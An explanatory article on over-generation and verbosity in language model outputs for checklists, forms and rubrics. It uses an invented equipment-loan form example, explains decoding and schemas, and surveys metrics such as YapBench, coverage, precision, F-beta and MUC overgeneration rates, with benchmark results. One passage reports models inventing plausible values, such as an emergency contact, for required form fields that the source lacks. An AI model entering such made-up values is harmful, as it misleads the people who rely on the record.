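# Over-generation and verbosity in language model outputs for checklists, forms and other structured tasks

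## What over-generation means in a checklist, list or form

Over-generation is producing more items, field values or text than a task needs. Researchers use the term mostly for language models, which are programs that write text in response to a written request (the prompt). It is easiest to see in answers with countable parts, such as a safety checklist, an application form or a list of a treatment's side effects. A model that writes thirty lines when ten would be enough has over-generated, even if all thirty are true.

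A structured output is an answer whose parts follow a prescribed arrangement. Some structured outputs serve people. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes a checklist as a cognitive aid that lists assessments or actions to carry out systematically. A team can read each line and then do it, or do the work first and then confirm it against the list. A form is a set of labelled blanks, called fields. Other structured outputs go straight to software, usually as JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values ("due_back": "12 May") and puts lists in square brackets. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) notes that such software needs output that keeps strictly to the agreed format. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points, for marking an answer. The countable unit in all of these is an item, which can be a checklist line, a form field,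 a list entry or a criterion.

The definition depends on what a task needs, and form designers have a working test for that. The UK government's guide *Structuring forms* tells designers to list the information they need before drafting, and to add a question only if they know why the service needs the answer, what they will do with it and how they will check it. The NHS's *Make sure you need each question* treats a question as essential if the user cannot get the service without answering it. The Irish government's *A question protocol for government forms* (2023) says that if an answer might be useful later, designers should add the question later. Checklist designers also have to avoid leaving out necessary items. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* (Conroy, Faught and colleagues, 2023) calls for a list that is not overly exhaustive but includes every critical or often missed step.

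All of these tests check whether an item is needed. Experiments more often compare a model's list with an expert's reference list, which is quicker but not quite the same. An expert can forget a needed item, and two experts can disagree, so an item missing from the reference list may still be needed.

### An equipment-loan form

Suppose a small office lends laptops, projectors and cameras to its staff and wants a form for the loans. An office manager who has worked at the lending desk for years writes five fields: borrower's name, email address, item and asset number, date lent, and date due back. From these, the office knows who has what, when it is due back and where to send a reminder. In this invented example, a language model given only the prompt "Write an equipment-loan form" produces fourteen fields: the manager's five and the nine below.

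| Extra field | What speaks for it | Why the expert leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | Helps to identify the borrower | The staff directory holds it |
| Department | Shows where the item has gone | The staff directory holds it |
| Purpose of the loan | Helps the office to judge a request | The office lends to all staff, whatever the purpose |
| Condition when lent | Could settle a dispute about damage | The desk inspects every item on return and keeps its own record |
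| Emergency contact | Gives a second way to reach the borrower | Nobody will ring a relative about a projector |
| Supervisor's approval | Could prevent misuse | Loans do not depend on approval |
| Borrower's signature | Shows agreement to the terms | Nobody checks it |
| Expected return date | Reminds the borrower | It repeats the date due back |
| Length of loan in days | Shows the period at a glance | The two dates already give it |

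The model also writes an opening line describing the form as comprehensive and professional, a sentence under each field explaining why it matters, and a closing offer to adapt the form to the office's needs.

### Four kinds of excess

Seven of the extra fields, from job title to signature, are unneeded items. None duplicates another field, but this office has no use for them. An unneeded item may contain nothing false. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked a model to list at least three requests from an email that contained only one, about how a colleague's working time divides up. The model returned that request, a remark about the accounting group, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". The last two are real text from the email, but neither is a request.

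Expected return date and length of loan in days are duplicates because they repeat information that other fields already hold. Duplicates are easier to remove than the emergency contact, since anyone can strike one out without losing information, while striking out the emergency contact requires a judgement about how the office works. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) separates these problems by counting generated criteria that match nothing in the reference list apart from pairs of generated criteria that are too similar. The two counts can differ because a criterion may match the reference list and still appear twice.

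Invented values appear only when a form is filled in. Suppose the office pastes a borrower's email into a model and asks for the completed record. The email mentions no emergency contact, but the form requires one. If the model writes in a plausible name and number, it has invented a value. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) includes test cases of this kind. In one, a support ticket for a phone call that nobody transcribed has a required field for the customer's mood, so any mood the model enters is invented. One kind of excess can also lead to another. The loan form didn't need an emergency-contact field, and without it there would have been no blank to fill. But needed fields carry the same risk if the email omits information such as the due date.

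The opening line, the explanations and the closing offer are padding text, meaning words around the items that the task does not call for. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024), a study of wordy answers to questions, defines a response as verbose if and only if fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models write) could carry the same meaning. The closing offer fits that definition more clearly than the sentence on why a field matters, because that sentence adds meaning, although nobody wanted it.

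Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition to detect model errors, used "overgeneration" for fluent text that the facts do not support, which covers little more than invented values. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, use it much more broadly. They apply it to machine translations that repeat a single word without end, add a prefix such as "Certainly!", or include two or three plausible words that the original lacks. They also found additions that a good human translator would have made, such as spelling out an acronym, so extra text is not excess if the reader needs it. "Padding" is ambiguous too. Barali and Paudel use it for surplus entries in a list. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, use "over-answering" for both redundant alternative solutions and wordy background.

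### Why the extra items look necessary

The middle column of the table causes the trouble. Every entry in it is reasonable, so a reviewer who considers the fourteen fields one at a time and asks whether each could be useful will probably keep most of them. To see the excess, the reviewer has to compare the whole list with its purpose and notice that a borrower must fill in fourteen blanks to take a projector to a meeting room. Signatures are a real example. According to the NHS guidance, paper forms often include a signature line, but few organisations authenticate the signatures.

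The designers' test works because designers have to say what somebody will do with an answer. Nearly any field would pass if they only had to say whether the answer could be useful. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line in a prompt that has a model write checklists for marking other models' answers. The prompt rules out questions that are "not absolutely essential", even where a "yes" would probably indicate a better response. Such questions are necessary-looking items, because they go with quality but the task does not require them. For the instruction to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the paper's example of a spurious criterion is whether the response is engaging. The same prompt opens by asking for an "exhaustive" checklist, so the model had to reconcile an instruction that favours more questions with one that favours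 fewer.

A list can also lack the most important item even when every item on it looks necessary. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of essential conditions, not an exhaustive checklist, and compares model-written rubrics with human ones. In one case, the request was for Java code that converts database queries from one system to another "to handle all the cases", which is not feasible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this. The model's rubric treated the demand as feasible and required a particular software library and design pattern, which were reasonable choices but not mentioned in the request.

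Some of the apparent over-generation may be due to missing information. A hospital that lends infusion pumps may well need the condition, the approval and the signature, and the one-line prompt did not mention the staff directory or the desk's inspection record. Missing information does not explain the duplicates, however.

### How a model writes a list, and how it stops

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities; a decoding procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text so far. The probability of a whole answer z = z₁ … z_T to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

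p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(z_T | x, z₁, …, z_(T−1))

A model stops writing when the decoding procedure picks a special token that marks the end of the sequence. After each item in a list, the next token can either start another item or begin to close the list, and nothing in the procedure fixes the number of items beforehand. The loan form has a fourteenth field because, after the thirteenth, the procedure picked a token that led to another field. The same mechanism can also end a list too soon, so it explains how a list gets its length but doesn't predict whether the list will be too long or too short.

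Developers can restrict the choice with a schema, a formal description of a valid record. Schemas are commonly written in JSON Schema, which, as Geng and colleagues explain, can specify the type of each value, the length of a list or the pattern that a piece of text must match. A schema can make a field required, or use the keyword minItems to set the minimum number of entries in a list. It can also include an escape value, such as null or "insufficient evidence", that lets the model leave a question unanswered.

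A developer can apply a schema in two ways, and the difference matters for later experiments. The first is to show the schema in the prompt, in which case the model can still depart from it. The second is to enforce it by constrained decoding, where a separate program works out before each step which tokens could still lead to a valid record. All other tokens get a score of minus infinity, and so a probability of zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. If the schema has a minItems of 3, the model cannot produce the closing bracket after only one or two entries.

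*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) formally describes a schema as defining a set of permitted token sequences, from which the output must come. For the email with one request, every permitted sequence contains at least three entries, so the model cannot return a truthful list of one. Constrained decoding guarantees the format of a record, but not that its values are true or useful.

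### How developers train and grade models

A model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on judgements about answers. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to score new answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward answers more probable. If answers with extra items receive higher rewards, for whatever reason, the model will tend to produce more items.

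A rubric can supply the reward in place of a single overall score. Dash and colleagues use the simplest version, in which the reward is the fraction of criteria that the answer satisfies. If the criteria are to have three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid a forbidden word, an answer that meets only the first two earns 2/3. The grader, which does the scoring, may be a person, an ordinary program or another language model. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge. In Dash and colleagues' experiments, the judge reads the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and outputs "yes" or "no".

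Most criteria that people think of first are presence-based, meaning that an answer meets them by including something, whereas an answer meets an absence-based criterion by leaving something out. Dhole and Agichtein use rubrics that allow for absence-based criteria by giving unwanted behaviour negative points. In the loan form example, a rubric with one criterion for each of the manager's five fields gives both the five-field form and the fourteen-field form 5/5. If a sixth criterion requires that the form have no field the office will not use, the short form scores 6/6 and the long one scores 5/6.

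### Whether models exceed experts

The loan form example assumes a model that writes too much. Whether real models list more than experts do depends on the task, the model and the method. Zhang and colleagues found that rubrics written by five automatic methods averaged between 4.4 and 15.4 criteria, depending on the method, while most human rubrics had four to six. *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?* (Seah, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) found that some models produced broad lists with many entries absent from the clinicians' reference list, while others produced accurate lists that missed many of the clinicians' entries. Long answers can also be incomplete. Engineers who assessed model answers to hardware-design questions for Hu and colleagues flagged 69.1% of them as verbose and judged that 49.0% failed to cover the expert's answer in full.

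## How excess items and excess length are measured

Whether a form counts as over-generated depends partly on the measure. The fourteen-field loan form contained all five of the office manager's fields, so its only fault was excess. Real outputs often omit items as well. A second invented draft of the form also has fourteen fields but lacks the borrower's email address, which the office needs for reminders.

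| Fields in the second draft | Match the manager's list? | Would the desk use them? | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower's name; item and asset number; date lent; date due back; return deadline | Yes | Yes, except that the return deadline repeats the date due back | 5 |
| Accessories lent; collection time; software needed; staff member who hands the item over; whether the item will leave the building; colleague who may return it | No | Yes | 6 |
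| Job title; emergency contact; signature | No | No | 3 |

The manager had not thought of the six fields in the middle row but can name a use for each. For instance, the desk staff would check that the charger came back with the laptop and tell the insurer when a camera left the building.

### Number of items

The crudest measure is the item count ratio, K/M, where K is the number of items the model generated and M is the number on the expert's list. For the second draft, the ratio is 14/5 = 2.8. Computing it takes no judgement, but it would be the same if all fourteen fields were useless.

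A low ratio does not rule out excess either. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of long expert writing tasks, compared expert-guided checklists with model-written ones. The expert lists for a legal, a healthcare and a chemistry task had 26, 29 and 6 items, and the model's had 20, 22 and 7, giving ratios of 0.77, 0.76 and 1.17. By ratio alone, the model seems to have written too little for the first two tasks. When the researchers read its items, they found that it had left out critical expert items and added unsuitable or redundant ones. For the legal task, for example, it added an item on whether a peer or legal expert had reviewed the summary.

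Experts choose how long to make their lists. *Autorubric* (2026) describes expert-written rubrics for 65 research questions, with 6 to 21 criteria each. The experts gave 35% of the criteria the lowest weight, which marks details that are nice to have. A model that wrote exactly the other 65% would produce 0.65 times as many items as the experts and would look too brief.

### Number of characters

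Item counts also ignore padding text. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured length directly with a benchmark called YapBench, published in January 2026. It has 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough. For each prompt the researchers wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They removed or rewrote prompts on which they kept disagreeing about the minimum. The score for one answer is the number of characters beyond the baseline:

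YapScore = max(0, response length − baseline length)

For the prompt "Count lines in file.txt", the baseline is a 14-character command. A 173-character answer that explains the command before and after giving it scores 159, the number of characters beyond the baseline. Borisov and colleagues did not count formatting marks or any reasoning text a model produces before its final answer. They averaged a model's median scores in three categories to get its YapIndex.

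| Category | Prompts | Example prompt and baseline | Lowest median excess | Highest median excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or ambiguous input | 60 | ":):):)" / "Could you clarify your question?" | 18 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1,199.5 (GLM-4.5) |
| Short factual question | 126 | "Who wrote 1984?" / "George Orwell" | 8.5 (GPT-5) | 1,125.5 (Qwen-Plus, reasoning on) |
| One-line code or command | 118 | "Count lines in file.txt using wc" / "wc -l file.txt" | 1.5 (Grok 4 Fast) | 2,096 (GLM-4.5) |

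Borisov and colleagues count 76 models in the ranking, but these come from 62 base models because some appear twice, with reasoning switched on and off. The YapIndex ranges 63-fold, from 22.7 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI. The middle of the ranking is about 274 characters. The estimate for GLM-4.5 is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly ±487 characters.

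A model's wordiness can vary with the type of prompt. GPT-5 had the lowest median excess on factual questions but a median excess of 272.5 characters on ambiguous inputs. GPT-4o's excess was 48.5 characters on factual questions and 395.5 on one-line commands. Gemini 3 Flash answered the bare prompt "42" with facts about molybdenum, rainbows, baseball and computer character codes. Turning on reasoning had no consistent effect on the length of the final answer. DeepSeek-V3.2's YapIndex fell from 426.2 to 215, while Qwen-Plus's rose from 267.3 to 800.3. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21 across 57 models).

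The researchers also calculated the cost of the excess by multiplying the extra tokens by each model's price per token. The highest cost was $2.71 per 1,000 prompts, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

YapBench tests short chat answers, not forms or checklists. Almost everyone would accept the same minimum answer to "Who wrote 1984?", but the minimum for a loan form depends on the office. Even the baseline for a simple fact can vary: the paper gives water's freezing point as "0°C" in one place and "0" in another. The researchers did not check whether answers were correct because they reasoned that nearly any model could answer these prompts, so a wrong answer of baseline length would score zero, the best possible score. On the loan form, a character count would lump together the useful accessories field, the useless emergency contact field and the closing offer of help. The models tested date from 2025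 or earlier.

Other automatic scores differ in how closely they track length. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, longer outputs tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.37) on BERTScore, which compares an output with a reference text. Scores for factual correctness had almost no correlation with length. Mistral Large 3 ranked first on factual correctness and sixteenth on BERTScore.

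### Coverage, precision and the unmatched-item rate

Finer measures compare the contents of the two lists. Suppose that H of the expert's M items have at least one match among the generated items, and that G of the K generated items match something on the expert's list. Then:

coverage = H / M

precision = G / K

unmatched-item rate = (K − G) / K = 1 − precision

In the second draft, five fields match four of the manager's five. Coverage is 4/5 = 0.80, precision is 5/14 = 0.36 and the unmatched-item rate is 9/14 = 0.64. The return deadline and another field both match the manager's "date due back", and both count towards precision, so these formulas do not penalise a duplicate of a wanted item. Zhang and colleagues use the same definitions but call the unmatched-item rate the "hallucination rate". That name is misleading for a list like this one, because six of the nine unmatched fields are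 useful and none states anything false.

Coverage can also carry weights. *Autorubric* gives the formula that the 65 research questions use:

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of expert item i, from 1 to 3, and cᵢ is 1 if the output contains the item and 0 if not. If the manager gave the email address a weight of 3 and the other four fields a weight of 1, the second draft's coverage would fall from 0.80 to 4/7 = 0.57. Weights lower the score more when an important item is missing, but they don't penalize extra items.

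Coverage alone cannot detect over-generation. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), pointed out that a system could get perfect coverage on every question by returning the entire document collection. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested a system that wrote criteria for marking four due-diligence tasks, in which a reviewer checks a company or supplier before a deal. The system produced between 336 and 478 criteria per task, where experts had written 58 to 73, and covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. When the researchers kept only the top 60 from an automatic ranking made without the experts' list, coverage fell to 34.9%. A ranking that used the experts' list still reached 87.6% with 60 criteria, so coverage fell because the automatic ranking left out relevant criteria that the system had produced. Measuring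 coverage at a fixed number of items, as this test does, stops a model from improving its score by writing more.

Some studies report coverage without precision. In its main comparison, *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a paper on rubrics for financial research, reports coverage and two measures of how closely scores from the generated and expert rubrics agree. None of these shows how many unwanted criteria the generated rubrics contain.

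Precision is easiest to interpret when no item outside the reference list could be correct. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, has a separate category for answers that contain every correct item plus at least one wrong one. Its example is a list of planets that contains the correct eight plus Pluto. An extra field on a loan form is harder to score because it may not be an error.

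For completed forms, researchers have long separated wrong values from values that should not be there. In the Message Understanding Conferences of the 1990s, teams built systems that filled in templates from news articles. As Sundheim explains in *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* (1992), the scoring at the third conference had implicitly encouraged systems to pursue high coverage at the cost of many spurious entries. The organisers therefore put more emphasis on a method that penalised missing and spurious information equally, both for whole templates and for single values. *MUC-7 Test Scores*, the score guide for the seventh conference, defines two rates:

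overgeneration = spurious values / all values the system entered

undergeneration = missing values / all values it could have entered

Suppose a model fills ten fields in a loan record. Six are correct, one has the wrong date, and three should have been left empty. Precision is 6/10 and the overgeneration rate is 3/10. The overgeneration rate counts only values entered in fields that should be empty, such as an invented emergency contact. The wrong date lowers precision but does not count as overgeneration, because that field needed a value.

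### One score for both: F-beta

A single figure makes it possible to rank models, and the usual one is the F-beta score. With P for precision and R for coverage (R because coverage is also called recall), the formula is:

F_β = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The F-measure weights coverage and precision equally at β = 1. A higher β favours coverage, and a lower one favours precision. Sundheim notes that before this measure, the conferences had no scientific basis for ranking a system with 50% coverage and 50% precision above one with 30% coverage and 70% precision. F1, the measure at β = 1, is 0.50 for the first system and 0.42 for the second.

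The second draft's scores depend on how precision is defined. Counting matches gives a precision of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.49. If the six useful extras count as wanted and the duplicate does not, ten of the fourteen fields are good, which raises precision to 0.71 and F1 to 0.75. The table also includes a four-field form that has no extras but is missing the email address.

| Form | Coverage | Precision | F0.5 | F1 | F5 |
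|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fields, no extras | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Second draft, precision by matching | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Second draft, precision by use | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

At β = 5 the ten additional fields barely lower the score, even if fields count as useful only when they match. At β = 0.5 they cut the score by more than half. No value of β is correct for every task, because a missed step in an emergency checklist may do far more harm than an unnecessary one, while the opposite may be true for a public form.

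The F1 of 0.75 is also slightly inconsistent, because the six useful fields count as correct in precision but are left off the list in coverage. *MUC-7 Test Scores* treats optional entries more evenly by adding those the system supplied to the number possible. Applying that method here would lengthen the manager's list to eleven fields, raising coverage to 10/11 = 0.91 and F1 to 0.80.

Voorhees treated optional items differently in a trial of eight systems that answered 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". Assessors listed the facts that a good answer could contain and marked some as vital. Only vital facts counted towards coverage. Assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer, wanted or not, so Voorhees based precision on length instead. Each listed fact in an answer, vital or not, added 100 characters to its allowance, and an answer within its allowance had a precision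 of 1. For longer answers, precision was the allowance divided by the length, so a 600-character answer with three listed facts scored 0.5.

The main results used β = 5, which Voorhees calls arbitrary. At that value, the top system averaged 936 characters per answer. At two lower values, a system averaging 165 characters per answer ranked first.

### Ratings of necessity

To get the figure of 10/14, somebody had to judge each field on its merits. Zhang and colleagues automated this kind of judgement by having a language model rate how necessary each criterion is, from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the user explicitly requested it or that no correct answer could do without it, a 3 means it is helpful but optional, and a 1 means it is irrelevant or invented. The ratings do not depend on a reference list, so an item that the expert forgot can still receive credit.

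The ratings depend on what information the rater is given. The model was given only the instruction and one criterion at a time. A rater with only that information could well give the signature field a 4, the score for a standard requirement that the request implies, and could not detect that the return deadline repeats the date due back. The model also gave the lowest score to 10.1% of the criteria that humans had written. Either the human lists contained irrelevant criteria or the model scored some of them incorrectly, and the ratings alone don't show which.

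Rating the whole list avoids part of this problem. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a language model compares two complete rubrics and scores coverage and precision from 0 to 10. The model is instructed to look for shared concerns and ignore differences in wording or in how finely each rubric divides them. This suits lists that differ in their level of detail, but a precision score of 6 does not identify which items to remove. The score also depends, again, on a reference list.

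Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, measured how much criteria overlap by having a model edit answers to 105 health questions. Each edit changed an answer as little as possible so that it passed or failed one criterion. If another criterion on the same list also changed between pass and fail, they counted the two as overlapping. Expert lists overlapped more than those of any of the three models tested. By this measure, 53% of the experts' criteria that the original answer had passed were redundant, as were 29% of those it had failed. Some of this overlap may come from the editing, since a single edit can alter several things at once, but the result suggests that duplicates can inflate M as well as K.

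### Errors in the reference list and the matching

Gaps in the expert's list raise the unmatched-item rate. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) compared AI literature searches with the works that human authors had cited. The human citation lists scored 47 to 51 for semantic relevance, well below the AI systems' top-ranked results. This does not prove that the human authors should have cited the papers the AI systems found, because a relevant paper is not always a necessary citation.

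The way researchers build a reference list can also raise the unmatched-item rate. For Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, two annotators wrote a rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria that had consensus and dropped those that seemed non-essential. This produces a reliable minimum, but a criterion that only one qualified annotator wanted could count as a "hallucination" when a model writes it. A match also doesn't prove that an item is useful. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklist items that hurt evaluation often overlapped with human-written ones.

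In Voorhees's trial, disagreement between assessors affected absolute scores more than rankings. Two assessors judged every answer, each with their own list of facts. The best system averaged 0.688 with one assessor and 0.757 with the other, but the two rankings differed only in the order of two systems with nearly equal scores. Comparisons of excess between models may therefore be reliable even when assessors disagree on the exact amount.

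Scores also depend on how finely a list divides its content. If the second draft replaced "borrower's name" with separate fields for first, middle and last name, it would have sixteen fields. A lenient matcher would accept all three, raising precision from 0.36 to 7/16 = 0.44 even though the form was longer. A strict matcher would reject all three as narrower than the manager's field, lowering precision to 4/16 = 0.25 and coverage to 0.60. Dash and colleagues list both over-splitting and under-splitting among the common faults of generated checklists. One of their under-split examples checks both that the answer mentions Paris and that it has three bullet points.

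One remedy is to break the generated and expert rubrics into their smallest parts before comparing them, as *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) does with a language model. A judge then measures coverage by checking whether the generated rubric as a whole implies each part of the expert rubric, and precision by checking whether the expert rubric implies each part of the generated one. This allows two generated items to cover one expert item together. The result still depends on the model that does the splitting, and a repeated requirement still counts as precise.

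Language models usually do the matching as well, and the results depend heavily on their instructions. Zhang and colleagues accept a match only if both criteria check the same constraint and would pass or fail essentially the same answers. On 200 generated criteria, their matching model agreed with human experts 79% of the time, and a second model agreed with the first on 85% of the full set. These rates are not corrected for chance agreement, which would happen fairly often because more than half of the generated criteria matched nothing under every method they tested. Karkehabadi and colleagues used the same model to write criteria and to match them, without a human check. They also told it to judge whether criteria stated the same requirement when measuring coverage, but to judge usefulness when measuring precision.

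Dhole and Agichtein compute coverage and precision by giving every pair of criteria a similarity score rather than a yes-or-no match. To get precision, they take each generated criterion's best score and average these scores. A vague criterion that loosely resembles several expert ones can therefore earn partial credit. Their count of unmatched criteria does need a similarity cut-off, and the count changes with the cut-off they choose. Skalnes and colleagues applied this method to model-written health rubrics and got F1 scores of about 0.5. When they changed the prompt so that two criteria matched only if one logically implied the other, F1 dropped to as low as 0.1. A difference in precision between two studies may therefore come from the prompts used to match criteria rather than from the models.

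## Comparisons with lists and answers written by experts

Any comparison between a model's list and an expert's list depends on the instructions each received. Both sets of instructions are public for RubricBench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026. It has 1,147 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, and a label marks the one that people preferred. About a third of the requests are general chat, roughly a quarter are coding and another quarter science or mathematics, and the rest test instruction-following and safety. Nine annotators wrote rubrics from the requests alone, most with four to six items. Five automatic methods generated rubrics for comparison.

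| Method | Items per rubric | Coverage | Unmatched-item rate | Unmatched items per rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% | 2.4 |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% | 10.1 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% | 10.0 |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% | 11.2 |

The last column is an estimate, obtained by multiplying the average length by the unmatched-item rate.

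Auto-Rubric, CheckEval and OpenRubric look like clear cases of over-generation. Their rubrics are about three times as long as most human ones, and ten or eleven of their items match nothing the annotators wrote. They still miss 46% to 60% of the annotators' criteria. TICK's rubrics are only slightly longer than the human ones, yet nearly three-quarters of their items are unmatched. A high share of unmatched items can therefore mean that a model chose different items rather than too many. RocketEval has the shortest rubrics and the highest precision (45.9%), and it covers more of the human criteria than TICK.

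### How many unmatched items are unneeded

The annotators had to write between two and ten items and include only essential ones. OpenRubric's prompt instead requires the model to isolate every constraint and sort the results into four groups, including one for optional points of style and one for pitfalls, defined as the inverse of the essential criteria. The prompt's example is a request for five bullet points on hydration. One criterion requires exactly five points, and a pitfall covers fewer or more than five. The example also checks for brand names twice. Some of OpenRubric's 15.4 items are therefore probably extras and duplicates produced by following the prompt.

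Models follow instructions about length fairly closely. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote an average of 4.63 items per checklist with the standard prompt. The average fell to 2.27 when the prompt asked for half as many items and rose to 6.98 when it asked for one and a half times as many.

The necessity ratings are a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues used the language model Claude 4.5 Haiku to score 574 human criteria and 732 generated ones. It gave 17.9% of the generated criteria the lowest score (irrelevant or invented), compared with 10.1% of the human criteria. The average scores were close, at 3.68 and 3.83 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues do not state which method produced the 732 criteria or how they selected them.

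If these ratings hold for the five methods in the table, at most about a third of any method's unmatched items belong in the lowest class. Many of the others were probably helpful but optional, and the annotators were told to leave such items out. Some will have checked nearly the same thing as a human criterion but in broader terms, which does not count as a match under the rules. The share of unneeded items is still at least 17.9%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many criteria scored 2, the rating for constraints the user probably did not care about.

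An unneeded criterion does more harm if it is also strict. Nearly every answer will pass a vague criterion, but one that requires a particular software library fails good answers that use another. Claude 4.5 Haiku rated 13.7% of the generated criteria as both strict and unneeded, compared with 8.4% of the human-written ones.

### How much human rubrics improve judging

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the rubrics work by having seven language models pick the better answer in each pair without a rubric, with a rubric each model had written itself, and with the human rubric.

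| Rubric | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 57.3% |
| The model's own | 46.7% | 60.4% |
| Human | 73.4% | 85.3% |

Replacing a model's own rubric with the human one raised accuracy by about 27 points for five of the models, and by 22 and 25 points for the other two. Two human annotators who judged 100 pairs were also more accurate with human rubrics (92%) than with generated ones (61%).

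These gains apply to difficult pairs. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone, as well as pairs with complex requests or faulty reasoning. This selection probably explains why some models did worse than chance without a rubric.

The gap could come from missing criteria or from surplus ones, and there is some evidence for both. An OpenRubric list covers 47.5% of the human criteria, which is two or three items from a typical human rubric, and adds about eleven that match none of them. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judged 58% of pairs correctly with lists of this kind, and 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric. The unmatched items may outweigh or contradict the useful ones. Alternatively, generated rubrics may cover the obvious requirements, which both answers meet,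 and miss the ones that separate them.

The results on safety requests support the second explanation. Gemini 3 Flash judged 25% to 29% of these pairs correctly with generated rubrics, but 89% to 91% with human ones, which specified when an answer should refuse. The same problem appears with a vague question about the savings on "120000 for 30 year". The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing interest rate, while the generated rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

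Generating more rubrics did not fill these gaps. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of generated rubrics per request from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy barely changed.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got better results by searching for specific gaps. They had a model write poor answers that passed every criterion in a generated rubric, then revise the rubric to catch them. One such answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, and it passed because the original rubric checked only the city's name. After up to seven rounds of revision, the rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 72.8% for a version that did not aim its test answers at weaknesses in the rubric. The study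 does not include expert lists, and the revisions also made vague criteria more precise, so adding missing items may not account for the whole gain.

### When the expert's list is longer

In *ExpertLongBench*, GPT-4o wrote fewer items than the experts for two of three tasks, even though its prompt asked for a detailed checklist covering "all essential aspects" of the task. The researchers reviewed GPT-4o's items by hand and counted faults of three kinds.

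| Task | Expert items | Model items | Subjective | Unsuitable or redundant | Too coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a legal case | 26 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Clinical note | 29 | 22 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Description of a molecule | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Across the three tasks, the researchers judged eight of the 49 generated items (16%) unsuitable or redundant. That is close to the 17.9% of generated criteria in Zhang and colleagues' lowest necessity class, although the definitions differ and 49 items is a small sample. Sixteen of the 49 items were subjective, including one about whether a legal summary was neutral, on which two reviewers could easily disagree.

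The model's lists omitted some of the experts' items, such as the conjugate acid and conjugate base in the chemistry task. The researchers do not report how many were missing, and we cannot work out the number from the difference in list length, since the model's lists were shorter partly because they divided similar content into broader items. For example, its item on "assessment accuracy" in clinical notes combined symptom interpretation, diagnostic reasoning and fit with clinical guidelines.

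The experts also knew more about what the output was for. They spent over ten hours on the legal checklist, while the model worked from a short task description. Another experiment in the same study shows how much that knowledge can matter. The researchers asked two models to write a statement of facts for a legal appeal and scored the results against 41 expert items. Adding the full expert checklist to the prompt raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 6.2 to 32.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 7.9 to 28.6. Both scores remained low even with the experts' items in the prompt.

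Expert lists are also an imperfect standard. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* removed generated items one at a time and measured whether a small model's scores moved towards or away from the average human score. For one set of 50 tasks, it compared 158 influential items with checklists that people had written. Human-written items matched 75 of the 102 items that did the most harm, but only 29 of the 56 that helped.

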